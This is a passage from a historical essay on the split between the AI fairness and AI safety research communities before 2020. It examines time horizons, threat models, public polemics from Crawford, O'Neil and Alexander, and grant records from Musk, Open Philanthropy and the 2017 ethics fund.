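In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) of the AI Now Institute later tested the overlap directly by matching three of the five problems to real failures. Despite its date, the paper was probably written in about 2020, because it cites nothing more recent. One of its cases is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its operator was looking at a phone. The case resembles "absent supervision", a technical problem that safety researchers had already named,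 but federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". They found that Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did.

Another of their cases is IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre had spent $62 million. Because of privacy law, Watson learned from medical guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for patients' records. Doctors never became confident enough to use the tool on patients.

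Raji and Dobbe conclude that the safety vocabulary captures part of each failure. They object to its focus on the developer's control over the system and its assumption that the designer means well. A company may know that its product harms people with less money or influence, and build it anyway. So they disagree with Amodei and colleagues mostly about who is responsible and who gets hurt. The safety community tended to imagine a well-meaning designer whose mistake could endanger everyone, and the fairness community an institution that harms particular groups and has little reason to stop.

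### Four dimensions in place of two camps

Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge made a more general case against dividing the field by time. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, presented that February, argue that the two labels mix up four separate choices:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further into the future.
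- Certainty: whether to work on well-understood problems or on speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or to give priority to the very largest.

The distinctions between near-term and long-term AI issues are all matters of degree, and Prunkl and Whittlestone show that writers switch between them even within a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. As a result, some questions belong to neither camp. A biased system in use today could entrench inequality for generations, which combines current capabilities with long-term impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting such cases.

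The scheme works well on the founding documents. Karnofsky differs from Barocas and Selbst on all four dimensions, so the two-camp picture fits them. Amodei and colleagues fit it badly, because they wanted experiments on existing methods and avoided speculation. They differ from Barocas and Selbst mainly in their interest in more autonomous systems and larger accidents.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's example of the confusion is an exchange in *MIT Technology Review* in late 2016. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. Of the 80 leading AI researchers who answered his survey, 92.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. People can want to start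 preparing for a danger they think is distant. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now, and an argument about dates kept them from discussing it.

The exchange shows how an argument about time can hide an argument about priorities. But it is weaker evidence about the separation between the fairness and safety communities, because Etzioni did not speak for the fairness community. He was an AI developer, one of Baum's presentists. He was also an unlikely opponent of safety research, because in a 1994 paper he and Daniel Weld had called on the field to find ways of making software agents safe. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite that paper as an early contribution to their subject, as do Amodei and colleagues.

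Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped for more collaboration and placed their own research between the camps, which may have inclined them to see a spectrum where others saw a gap. They still thought the differences were real. They suspected that the tension between working on extreme harms and working on certain ones was "perhaps a central driver" of the divide. They also saw deeper disagreements behind that tension, about whether people alive today have a special claim on us, whether the worst off should come first, and whether anyone can usefully prepare for technology that does not yet exist.

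### Testing time horizon

The time-horizon explanation fits the timing, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were already separating present systems from future ones in 2011. Participants also drew the distinction themselves, so the explanation was not invented after the quarrels of 2023. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used "short-term" and "long-term" as headings, the AI Now organisers put "near-term" in a title, and in the press Crawford was contrasting distant fears with present problems by 2016.

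The difference between the communities is less clear than these labels suggest. Fairness researchers concentrated on current systems, but the safety agendas covered a wide range of time horizons. AI Now's organisers looked five to ten years ahead and Karnofsky looked twenty, which is a real difference but hardly one between the present and the distant future. Half of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's agenda dealt with short-term problems, and Amodei and colleagues wanted work to begin immediately.

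The time-horizon explanation accounts least well for what safety researchers omitted. If time horizon had kept the communities apart, safety researchers should have taken up discrimination when they turned to near-term problems. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark left it out of their short-term agenda, and Amodei and colleagues set it aside even though they knew the literature. These are only two documents, but they are among the most prominent of the period.

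### Testing threat models

Threat models explain the separation better than time horizons do. The two groups' threat models already differed by August 2014, when Barocas and Selbst were writing about job applicants and Bostrom and Yudkowsky about machines that no engineer could fully predict. Safety researchers also gave this difference as the reason for their choice of problems at the time. Karnofsky ranked risks by how extreme, sudden and neglected they were, and Amodei and colleagues called accidents a separate class of problem. Fairness researchers left less testimony, since lawyers writing about hiring had no need to explain why they were not writing about superintelligence, so we have to infer their reasons from their choice of subject.

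The two communities' threat models differed in whom they expected to be harmed, how badly, and by whom. They differed much less in how they expected the harm to happen, as the two descriptions of COMPAS show.

The evidence that different threat models kept the two communities apart is mixed. They sometimes had contact where the threats overlapped. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark included legal liability for robots in their agenda, cited the law professor Ryan Calo on it and thanked him for his comments. The following year Calo helped to organise the White House workshops and, with Crawford, wrote *There is a blind spot in AI research*, which criticised AI research from the fairness side. But Calo is one person, and the proxy problem is a better test because it was central to both fields. By the summer of 2016 researchers in each community had described it in print or in lectures, and COMPAS had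 made it front-page news. Six safety researchers had predicted fruitful work at the boundary with fairness. Different threat models can explain why those six chose to study accidents, but not why so few people in either community worked on the problem the two fields shared.

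## What each side wrote about the other before 2020: politics, class and personal hostility

COMPAS gave fairness and safety researchers a common problem, yet hardly any of them worked on it together. Perhaps they disliked each other or distrusted each other's politics. Several people expressed such feelings in print between 2015 and 2019.

What the two communities wrote about each other can bear on three claims. The most modest is that their members differed in politics or class. A stronger claim is that somebody said so at the time, and the strongest is that the difference kept people apart who would otherwise have worked together. An angry article proves that somebody voiced a difference, but it is much weaker evidence about working relations, because people can read it and still work together. It also matters who was writing, because some of the sharpest remarks came from AI developers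 and journalists.

### Two early critics from outside the fairness community

Andrew Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he made his remark about overpopulation on Mars. The Register reported it on 19 March 2015, about ten weeks after the Puerto Rico conference. According to Baum, Ng thought the future was too uncertain to consider usefully and wanted people to focus on more immediate, less ambiguous problems. Baum adds that researchers who feared another cycle of hype and disappointment could resent any mention of long-term AI.

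In the Mars remark, Ng was defending people who build AI, as Etzioni did the following year. The remark has nothing to do with race, wealth or discrimination. Developers of that period could be just as dismissive of fairness research. Hardt recalled in Simonite (2021), *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, that when he co-founded FAT/ML, "People thought it was silly to work on this." The usual view was that humans were biased and algorithms weren't. Hardt was speaking several years later, but his account suggests that the two communities had some of the same sceptics.

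The journalist Dylan Matthews made the argument from class in Vox that August, after attending a conference at Google on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose the causes where money and work do the most good. He was sympathetic to the movement, but the conference worried him. Its members were mostly white men, many of them in the technology industry, and they were turning from global poverty to preventing an AI catastrophe. Matthews suspected that computer scientists had persuaded one another that doing computer science was the best way to save the world.

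He also objected that nobody can tell whether a given research grant cuts the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, by far less, or not at all. The arithmetic depends on that number. If a billion billion people may one day live, a cut of one in a trillion is worth a million lives on paper, which is more than most charities can hope to save.

Matthews was a journalist who thought AI was displacing the fight against poverty. He was not defending research on biased algorithms. Still, his article made the argument from class publicly ten months before the fairness community's best-known version of it appeared.

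### Crawford on "affluent white men"

*Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (Crawford, 2016) appeared in the New York Times on 25 June, twelve days before Crawford and Whittaker chaired their symposium in New York. It began with the warnings from Musk and Bostrom, which had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". Crawford called this hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She argued that companies and public agencies were already using algorithms with sexism and racism built into them to categorise people and decide what to advertise to them. One of her examples was ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, published a month earlier.

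She wrote that the loudest voices warning about superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". But she argued that "the threats are here" for people who already faced marginalisation or bias.

These are separate arguments. The argument about distraction assumes that attention is scarce, so a conference on superintelligence takes attention away from other problems. It could be right even if superintelligence is a real danger. The argument about affluent white men is about what people notice. Someone no bank has ever turned down because of his postcode may not think about credit scores.

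Crawford's guess about how people choose their problems is reasonable. It isn't good evidence about whether the danger is real, since rich people's fears can be well founded, and her "perhaps" suggests she did not mean it as a refutation. It also fits the safety community's founders less well than it might seem, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about a biased mortgage algorithm and then decided to work on a different problem.

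Crawford criticised famous people who gave public warnings, not technical safety research. Her article came out four days after the research agenda in which Amodei and colleagues expressed support for work on fairness, which is too close together for either text to be a reply to the other. The two differ sharply in tone, and someone who read only her article would have thought the two sides further apart than someone who read only the agenda.

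In August, Boing Boing's *Forget Skynet* (2016) presented a cruder version of Crawford's argument, under the headline that AI was already making things terrible for people who "aren't rich white dudes". Crawford had softened this remark with "perhaps", but the headline made it the main point. One commenter replied that algorithms are not the same thing as AI, and another thanked that commenter for summing up what was wrong with the article.

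In October 2016 Crawford and Calo made the charge of distraction again in *Nature*, but most of their article was about research methods. Hospitals and courts were using autonomous systems, and nobody had an agreed way to measure their lasting effects on the people concerned. Crawford and Calo reviewed three common responses:

- a company releases a system and then complies with whatever rules apply
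- designers try to build good values into the system from the start
- philosophers discuss thought experiments, such as whom a driverless car should hit

They found all three inadequate and called for a "social-systems analysis", which would follow a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation. They were criticizing positions rather than people, and Calo was on speaking terms with the other side.

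### Gebru's letter about OpenAI

Timnit Gebru became one of the safety community's fiercest critics after 2020, so a text of hers from 2015 would be important evidence that the hostility began earlier. In December 2015, when Gebru was a doctoral student at Stanford, Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. Blockchain News' *Timnit Gebru Discusses the Early Perception of OpenAI* (2025) reports that in February 2025 she drew attention to a 2015 piece in which she doubted that the founders were as benevolent as people claimed.

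A news feed for cryptocurrency traders is a poor source for the piece, and there is no good evidence that it circulated in 2015. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) recounts Gebru's early criticism of the field but doesn't mention the piece, which seems to have become widely known only later. If Gebru did write it in 2015, it shows what one graduate student thought of OpenAI's founders, but a text that few people had read cannot have kept many researchers in the two communities apart.

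In December 2016, Gebru posted on Facebook after returning from the NIPS conference in Barcelona, where she had counted six other Black attendees among several thousand people. "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," she wrote. She was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the A.I. community". She argued that if the field excluded many people, its technology would benefit a few and harm a great many. According to Metz, the AI community "buzzed about the mini-manifesto".

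Gebru dismisses the safety community's central fear in her opening sentence, but the rest of the post is about AI researchers in general. She had reason to be angry with them. Simonite reports that at a Google party during the previous year's conference, a group of strangers in Google Research T-shirts treated her as a photo opportunity. One hugged her, and another kissed her on the cheek and took a picture.

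She was also not yet part of the fairness community. She was studying computer vision and did not attend FAT/ML in 2016 or 2017. In the summer of 2017 she joined a Microsoft research group that had been involved in the workshops from early on.

Margaret Mitchell, who later led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, made the same complaint in 2016. Metz recounts that she told Bloomberg News that AI had a "sea of dudes" problem, and estimated that in five years she had worked with hundreds of men and about ten women. Gebru and Mitchell were describing a conference and an industry that both communities belonged to. The lack of women and Black researchers may have made AI as a whole unwelcoming, but it does not explain why the researchers who stayed split into two groups.

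### O'Neil's four kinds of futurist

The most personal of these exchanges took place in October 2017, when O'Neil published the essay "Know Thy Futurist" in *Boston Review*. She announced it on 4 October in *Essays* (mathbabe, 2017). O'Neil had attended the first FAT/ML workshop and had since written the bestseller *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

In *Know Thy Futurist*, extracted in e-flux Conversations, O'Neil sorted people who think about the future into four groups and described the members of each. She grouped them by whether they believed in a singularity, a moment when technology improves so fast that it fundamentally changes human existence, and by whether they were excited or afraid.

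| | Mostly excited | Mostly worried |
|---|---|---|
| Believe in a singularity | Optimists such as Kurzweil; the most male group | People who fear advanced AI; mostly men, but with more women |
| Don't believe in one | Enthusiasts for new technology, such as Bitcoin; more women still | Critics of biased algorithms; mostly women, gay men and people of colour |

O'Neil wrote that futurists' choices were "often driven by their emotions", and that the differences between the groups would show their values, their audiences and "what product they are peddling". She found Musk hard to place because he both expected a singularity and feared it. Despite his stated fear, she thought he probably belonged with the optimists because he was enormously rich and powerful.

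Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger who was close to the safety community but did not do AI research, replied on 9 October. In *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), he complained that O'Neil had described everybody's race, sex and social class but had given no argument about whether a singularity would happen. He said she had dismissed people because many of them were white men who had "never been oppressed". All five of her examples of a worrying technology were forms of algorithmic bias.

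Alexander was especially angry about O'Neil's claim that, for the average person, there was no difference between a singularity and a world in which automated decisions already "consistently and secretly" put them on the losing side. He replied that a bad singularity would kill the average person along with everybody else, "rich and poor, old and young, black and white". He has a point, because a danger that threatens everyone cannot be only a problem for the rich. O'Neil may have meant only that people who have no say in today's systems wouldn't have any in tomorrow's either. That would not have answered his objection, but it is a fairer complaint than the one he attacked.

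Alexander also argued that the groups were mostly on good terms. His example was the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. He said that organisers who cared mainly about the far future had invited leading experts on algorithmic bias, given the subject plenty of time, and had everyone sign principles that urged work on it. That last claim is generous, because none of the 23 Asilomar principles mentions bias or discrimination by name, though they do ask that people be able to audit any automated system involved in judicial decisions and that AI respect human rights and cultural diversity.

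O'Neil and Alexander both attacked people. She guessed at the emotions and commercial motives of whole groups. He compared her essay to a crude religious tract and suggested she cared about the future only as a way of "sending the right class signals". He said he was writing because the essay was typical, and that probably most of what he read about the future or Silicon Valley took the same view. A few months earlier he had been "really mad" at Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who had criticised belief in superintelligence, although he thought about half of Cegłowski's case was real argument.

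This is good evidence that by late 2017 people near the safety community felt critics were attacking them for who they were. But Alexander was describing magazine articles, and he did not report that a fairness researcher had snubbed a safety researcher, or the reverse.

### What safety researchers wrote about fairness

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied to the charge that longer-term safety work distracts from "real" problems. She wrote that she often heard this from machine-learning researchers and in the media. The "real" problem was sometimes algorithmic bias and sometimes unemployment, privacy or the difficulty of interpreting what a system does. She asked what immediate and longer-term work could be competing for, and considered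 media attention, money and talent.

She agreed with Crawford almost entirely about media attention. She wrote that most articles about advanced AI were alarmist "Terminator-ridden pieces", which had annoyed AI researchers and led some of them to reject a caricature of the argument. She would be very happy if journalists stopped writing about superintelligence altogether and covered the safety and ethics of existing systems instead.

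She saw little competition for money. Donors such as Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project gave because they cared about advanced AI, and would probably not have paid for work that applied only to current systems. The safety community was also still too small to drain talent from other work. The two subjects attracted different people, with those who cared mainly about social justice more likely to study algorithmic bias and those who cared mainly about the long-term future more likely to study superintelligence.

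Krakovna's answer leaves out competition for attention. Talk of superintelligence might have influenced what officials and students thought important, even if no donor would have redirected any money. The little evidence about officials does not suggest that they were distracted. Baum quotes a report that many speakers at the 2016 White House events stressed short-term concerns over long-term ones.

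She called people who care about current systems and people who care about future ones "natural allies" and asked both groups to avoid "status contests". Few safety researchers were so explicit. The agendas of 2015 and 2016 had covered fairness research briefly or not at all, but none of them attacked fairness researchers or questioned their motives.

Baum wrote that to a futurist, most near-term issues are "trivial detail", and that may include racial bias in sentencing. He admitted that this ranking "can seem harsh". He was explaining the view rather than defending it, but a fairness researcher who read it might well have found it more offensive than a rude blog post, even though it was polite.

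Most of the public criticism, then, came from the fairness side, and most of the friendly overtures came from people working on long-term risks. Safety researchers may have been more generous, but they also had less reason to complain. Bostrom and Musk were already in the headlines, while fairness researchers were trying to get people to notice harm to defendants and job applicants. Safety researchers also wanted to look respectable to the rest of machine learning, and publicly attacking people who studied discrimination would not have helped.

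### The peacemakers as witnesses

Attempts to reconcile the two sides are useful evidence that they were in dispute. Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 6 October 2016 that experts were divided over superintelligent computers, and he quoted Crawford's line about distraction as an example. He thought the two sides had more in common than they realised. In his view, a military drone that kills civilians and a stock-trading superintelligence that physically attacks people would both cause harm as a side effect of some other goal, and nobody yet knew how to prevent such side effects.

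In his longer article, published online in 2017, he called the debate between presentists and futurists "sometimes bitter". He proposed a different division, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. To show how this would work, he rewrote the opening of Crawford's article. His version names "intellectual triumphalism" as the distraction, in place of fear of superintelligence, and lists discrimination and existential risk in the same paragraph as problems that deserve attention.

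Baum's presentists include AI developers such as Ng and Etzioni, so much of the bitterness he noticed may have been between futurists and the engineers who thought them unscientific. His article is good evidence of a dispute about future AI, but weaker evidence of one between the fairness and safety communities.

Baum's proposed reconciliation also slightly favored the futurists. He expected that if more AI researchers came to care about society, some would go on to think about future generations and become futurists. He called this a "win-win", and it may have been one, but he was offering fairness researchers an alliance in which some of them would eventually join the other side.

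Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge research centres, were more even-handed. Their paper *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", one working on immediate challenges and the other on longer-term, less certain ones. They considered it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as entirely disconnected, as observers often did. They argued that long-term researchers should pay attention to current issues, because policies and collaborations that begin now could shape what happens later. Short-term researchers, they wrote, could use the long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency planning.

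They wrote "seemingly" because they thought the problems were connected, and they hoped to bring the researchers closer together. They called the situation a "disconnect". So at the beginning of 2019, two people who knew the field well described the separation without treating it mainly as a feud.

### Did politics and class differ?

Writers in these years were fairly sure that the two communities differed in race, sex and wealth, but none of them counted the members of each. Crawford described the loudest voices in a public debate, and O'Neil gave her impression of four large groups. Gebru and Mitchell counted people, but across AI as a whole.

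Some of the impressions may have been right. The effective altruists whom Matthews met were mostly white men in technology, and many of the fairness community's prominent figures were women. But the two sides differed less clearly in class, if class means income and education. Crawford worked for Microsoft, and Hardt was at IBM when he co-founded FAT/ML. O'Neil has a doctorate from Harvard and has worked in finance, according to TIME's *Cathy O'Neil*. Amodei was at Google when he and his colleagues wrote their agenda. All of them belonged to the educated elite, and several worked for companies the fairness community criticised.

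The critics also disagreed about why rich white men would fear AI. In a 2019 memoir, excerpted in *Panic and Privilege* (McCorduck, 2020), the historian of AI Pamela McCorduck attributed all the alarm to "privileged white men". She joked to friends that these men had always been the smartest people on the block and could not bear the thought of something smarter. Crawford had suggested that such men feared a distant predator because nothing nearer threatened them, whereas McCorduck thought they feared AI because it immediately threatened their standing. Both explanations fit the same men, which shows how easily one can invent a motive to fit a demographic fact. McCorduck belonged to neither community, and she was defending AI against its critics.

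Party politics hardly comes up. In 2016 Baum wrote that a "libertarian ideology that pervades much of the tech world" made regulation harder and hurt efforts to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, but he was describing the technology industry. The clearest statement of a political difference between the communities is Krakovna's remark about social justice and the long-term future, which she made in passing and without data.

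### Did hostility keep people apart?

Public hostility came too late to have started the separation. Each community had its own meeting by the first week of 2015, before Ng's remark and about a year and a half before Crawford's article. The two communities could easily have differed in politics before then, but the articles do not show whether anyone acted on that difference.

Researchers also showed little personal hostility toward each other in print. Crawford named Musk and Bostrom, O'Neil speculated about groups of futurists, and Alexander was a blogger attacking an essayist. No fairness researcher in these texts attacks anyone who wrote a technical safety paper, and no safety researcher attacks a paper on fairness. Nobody reports turning down a co-author or avoiding a workshop because of the other side's politics. People rarely publish such things, so the lack of reports proves little,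 but the claim that hostility drove colleagues apart before 2020 needs evidence beyond these polemics.

The two communities stayed separate even where there was no sign of ill will. Amodei and his co-authors welcomed fairness research in their agenda, and according to Baum, Amodei said that people concerned with near-term AI and people concerned with long-term AI had both praised the agenda. If dislike had been the main obstacle, people like these should have started collaborating, but they rarely did.

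Politics may still have mattered in the way that Krakovna described, by influencing which field people entered. Suppose that half of the graduate students who want to do good with machine learning care most about racial justice and half care most about future generations. If nearly all of the first group choose fairness and nearly all of the second choose safety, the two communities will have different politics and few joint papers, even if everyone is on friendly terms. Some students might have decided which community was for people like them after reading the angry articles of 2016 and 2017, although nobody at the time recorded choosing a field for that reason.

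## Grant records: whether the money came from different sources

Funding could have kept the two communities apart even if their members got along. Suppose one donor pays only for work on biased algorithms and another only for work on loss of control. A graduate student who needs a salary will join one side and go to the meetings its donor pays for. This could explain the separation only if the two communities had different donors and the money arrived early enough to cause it.

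### Who paid

Elon Musk made the first large gift for safety research. On 15 January 2015, ten days after the Puerto Rico conference, CSER (2015), the existential-risk centre at Cambridge, announced that he was giving $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for a grants programme, most of it for technical research. The other big donor was Open Philanthropy, funded from the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). It added money to Musk's programme, for reasons explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (Open Philanthropy, 2015), and then funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Russell's center at Berkeley and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from the money itself, because Karnofsky would join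 the laboratory's board. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Good Ventures, 2019) records a small supplement for Russell's center.

Fairness research relied on technology companies and on older foundations with broad interests. In 2013 danah boyd of Microsoft Research founded Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. She had a "generous gift" from Microsoft, according to its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* reported in January 2015 that the MacArthur Foundation had added $1.2 million. The Ford Foundation (2014) and the Sloan Foundation (*Data & Society Research Institute*, 2015) made smaller grants.

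Much more money arrived in January 2017, when five donors announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) gives each donor's share.

The records for AI Now are less complete. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI Now Institute’s Policy Research Program* (2019) gives the only firm figure. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, also has a 2017 grant from Luminate, another of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's organisations, but lists it twice, so the entry may be unreliable.

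| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Microsoft | Data & Society | Not published |
| November 2014 | Ford Foundation | Data & Society | $100,000 |
| By January 2015 | MacArthur Foundation, according to Inside Philanthropy | Data & Society | $1.2 million in two grants |
| January 2015 | Elon Musk, according to CSER | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| 2015 | Sloan Foundation | Data & Society | $49,975 |
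| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 over five years |
| January 2017 | Reid Hoffman ($10 million), Omidyar Network ($10 million), Knight Foundation ($5 million), Hewlett Foundation ($1 million), Jim Pallotta ($1 million) | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million |
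| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years |
| 2017 | Luminate, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide | AI Now | $1.5 million (unconfirmed) |
| August 2019 | Ford Foundation | AI Now | $250,000 |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy, according to Good Ventures | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $200,000 |

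Some of these amounts were pledges, and researchers received less. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) evaluated the 2017 fund for its donors and reported that it raised $26 million, without Pallotta's share, and awarded about $23 million. The OpenAI grant is also hard to class as safety money, because Open Philanthropy itself wrote that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art.

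Excluding OpenAI, the safety grants in the table total about $21 million, less than the 2017 fund alone. The table is incomplete for both communities, but it does not show that safety was much better funded than fairness. Crawford was right when she complained in June 2016 that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars. But seven months later, donors had pledged more to AI ethics than Musk and Open Philanthropy had given to safety by then, again excluding OpenAI.

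Both communities were small by current standards. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The FTX Future Fund, a short-lived donor to safety research, did not open until 2022.

### What the safety money paid for in 2015

The Future of Life Institute ran an open grant competition with Musk's money. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won. The institute planned to award about $7 million, but its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the figure as $6.5 million. Because anyone could apply, the results are a fair guide to how broadly the donors and reviewers interpreted "safety".

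They understood it quite widely, judging by the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Many of the projects were what one would expect. Russell wanted machines to learn people's preferences by watching them, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wanted to build toy models of an agent that would let its programmers correct its goals. But several winners worked on law, jobs or systems already in use:

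- Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous system breaks the law or hurts someone.
- Michael Webb asked how governments could tax and redistribute income as machines took over more work, without discouraging further progress.
- Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work.
- Michael Wellman looked at whether trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets, where they already did much of the buying and selling.
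- Manuela Veloso worked on robots that could explain their choices, which a fairness researcher might have called transparency.

None of the summaries is about discrimination. Vincent Conitzer's comes closest, since he hoped that people would compare their own moral judgments with a machine's and notice where they had been partial, but that concerns bias in people. The grants covered liability and employment but not discrimination, as did the agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. They match because the institute published that agenda alongside its call for proposals. Leaving discrimination out might have been an oversight in January, but by July the institute's funding had followed the same pattern.

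We don't know whether anyone applied for money to study discrimination. Open Philanthropy reported that some applicants were unsure which research was eligible, so a fairness researcher might have read the call and concluded it was meant for others.

In 2015, safety donors made one award for bringing separate groups together. Wendell Wallach of Yale received $180,000 for a series of workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. He wrote in his summary that people trying to make machines behave ethically were often "unaware of efforts in complementary fields" and so missed chances to work together. He was describing many small groups rather than a split between fairness and safety, but he did blame ignorance for the lack of collaboration.

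### What the ethics fund paid for

The announcement of the 2017 fund mentioned loans, jobs and news, and included the question of how to achieve "accountable and fair AI". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab ran the fund and, according to Etulain and colleagues, received five awards totaling $14.5 million, or 62% of the total. Other grantees included AI Now, Data & Society and the FAT/ML conference.

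The fund also supported work beyond fairness, including research on fake news, investigative journalism, tools for fact-checkers and a campaign against face surveillance in Massachusetts. Its first round concentrated on "media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles", according to the Knight Foundation's president, Alberto Ibargüen, quoted by Omidyar Network. Safety researchers also discussed autonomous vehicles at length.

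### Donors on both sides

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gave to both communities. OpenAI named him among its donors when it launched in December 2015, and just over a year later he put $10 million into the ethics fund. In the fund's announcement he used the fairness community's language, saying that AI was influencing criminal justice and health care, "yet data and code behind those decisions can be largely invisible". His gifts are weaker evidence of overlap than they first appear, because OpenAI was mainly building AI, but he evidently did not think he had to choose between the two.

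The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, is a better example. It was giving Russell about $1.5 million over ten years, according to Open Philanthropy. It also funded the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which opened in October 2016 and later received a grant from the ethics fund. Stephen Cave, who directed the centre, and Jess Whittlestone, who worked there, both later wrote articles against dividing AI research into near-term and long-term camps.

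At the one centre that clearly received both kinds of money, people did try to bring the communities together, as the funding explanation predicts. But this is a single case, and the interest in both subjects may have come before the money. A centre whose staff already wanted to work on both would find it easier to raise money from both kinds of donor.

Technology companies also paid for both kinds of work, often through salaries. Google employed both Amodei and Whittaker. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) still lists Google and Microsoft Research beside the names of AI Now's two founders. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, names Microsoft Research and DeepMind among the institute's past funders. If that is correct, DeepMind both funded AI Now and employed safety researchers such as Krakovna. AI Now has since stopped taking money from the companies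 it studies, so its current policy doesn't describe its early funding.

Sharing an employer did little to bring people from the two communities together. Amodei and Whittaker worked for the same company, and each helped produce a prominent document in 2016, but the two documents have no author in common. This is only weak evidence against the funding explanation, because a large company has many budgets and two of its employees may never meet.

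Public money also crossed the divide between the two communities. The National Science Foundation supported Data & Society from 2014. Open Philanthropy noted in a review of the 2015 awards that Russell had pressed the same agency to put language like the Future of Life Institute's into one of its calls for proposals.

The two largest safety donors, however, seem to have given the fairness community nothing. Data & Society publishes a list of its donors for every year since 2013. Microsoft, MacArthur, Ford and Knight appear repeatedly, and the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies had set up, appears in 2018. Neither Musk nor Open Philanthropy is listed for any year up to 2019, though some donors from 2016 onwards are anonymous. The list is consistent with Krakovna's account of what these donors would fund. The funding explanation's premise that the two communities had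 different funders therefore holds for the biggest individual donors, but not for companies or public agencies.

### Which came first

The large grants came too late to have started the separation. FAT/ML held its first workshop more than two years before the ethics fund existed. The Future of Life Institute held its Puerto Rico conference before Musk gave it $10 million, and he said he gave the money because so many leading researchers had agreed that safety mattered. MIRI had existed since about 2000 when Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2016. OpenAI was over a year old and had other income when it received its grant. Crawford and Whittaker held their New York symposium in July 2016, before the ethics fund started, although they opened their institute after it.

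Russell's center was one of two organisations that did depend on money from the beginning. He told Open Philanthropy that he would not plan to announce a center of this kind without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. But he was already doing the research, had helped to write its agenda, and had received about $340,000 for it from the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy's grant created an institution around this existing research programme.

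The other was Data & Society, which boyd founded with Microsoft's money a year before the first FAT/ML workshop. Microsoft could therefore have influenced fairness research early on. It is harder to see how the company could have turned that research away from safety, since mainstream machine learning had hardly any safety research in 2013.

A weaker version of the funding explanation is still consistent with the timing. MIRI had funders during its first fifteen years, and they may have helped shape the safety community's character, but we can't tell how much from the grants of 2015 to 2019.

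### How money could have prolonged the separation

Once the money arrived, it could have kept researchers in their separate communities. Open Philanthropy filed its AI grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", part of its programme on global catastrophes. The category followed from Karnofsky's ranking of risks, and a researcher who studied biased lending had no obvious place to apply.

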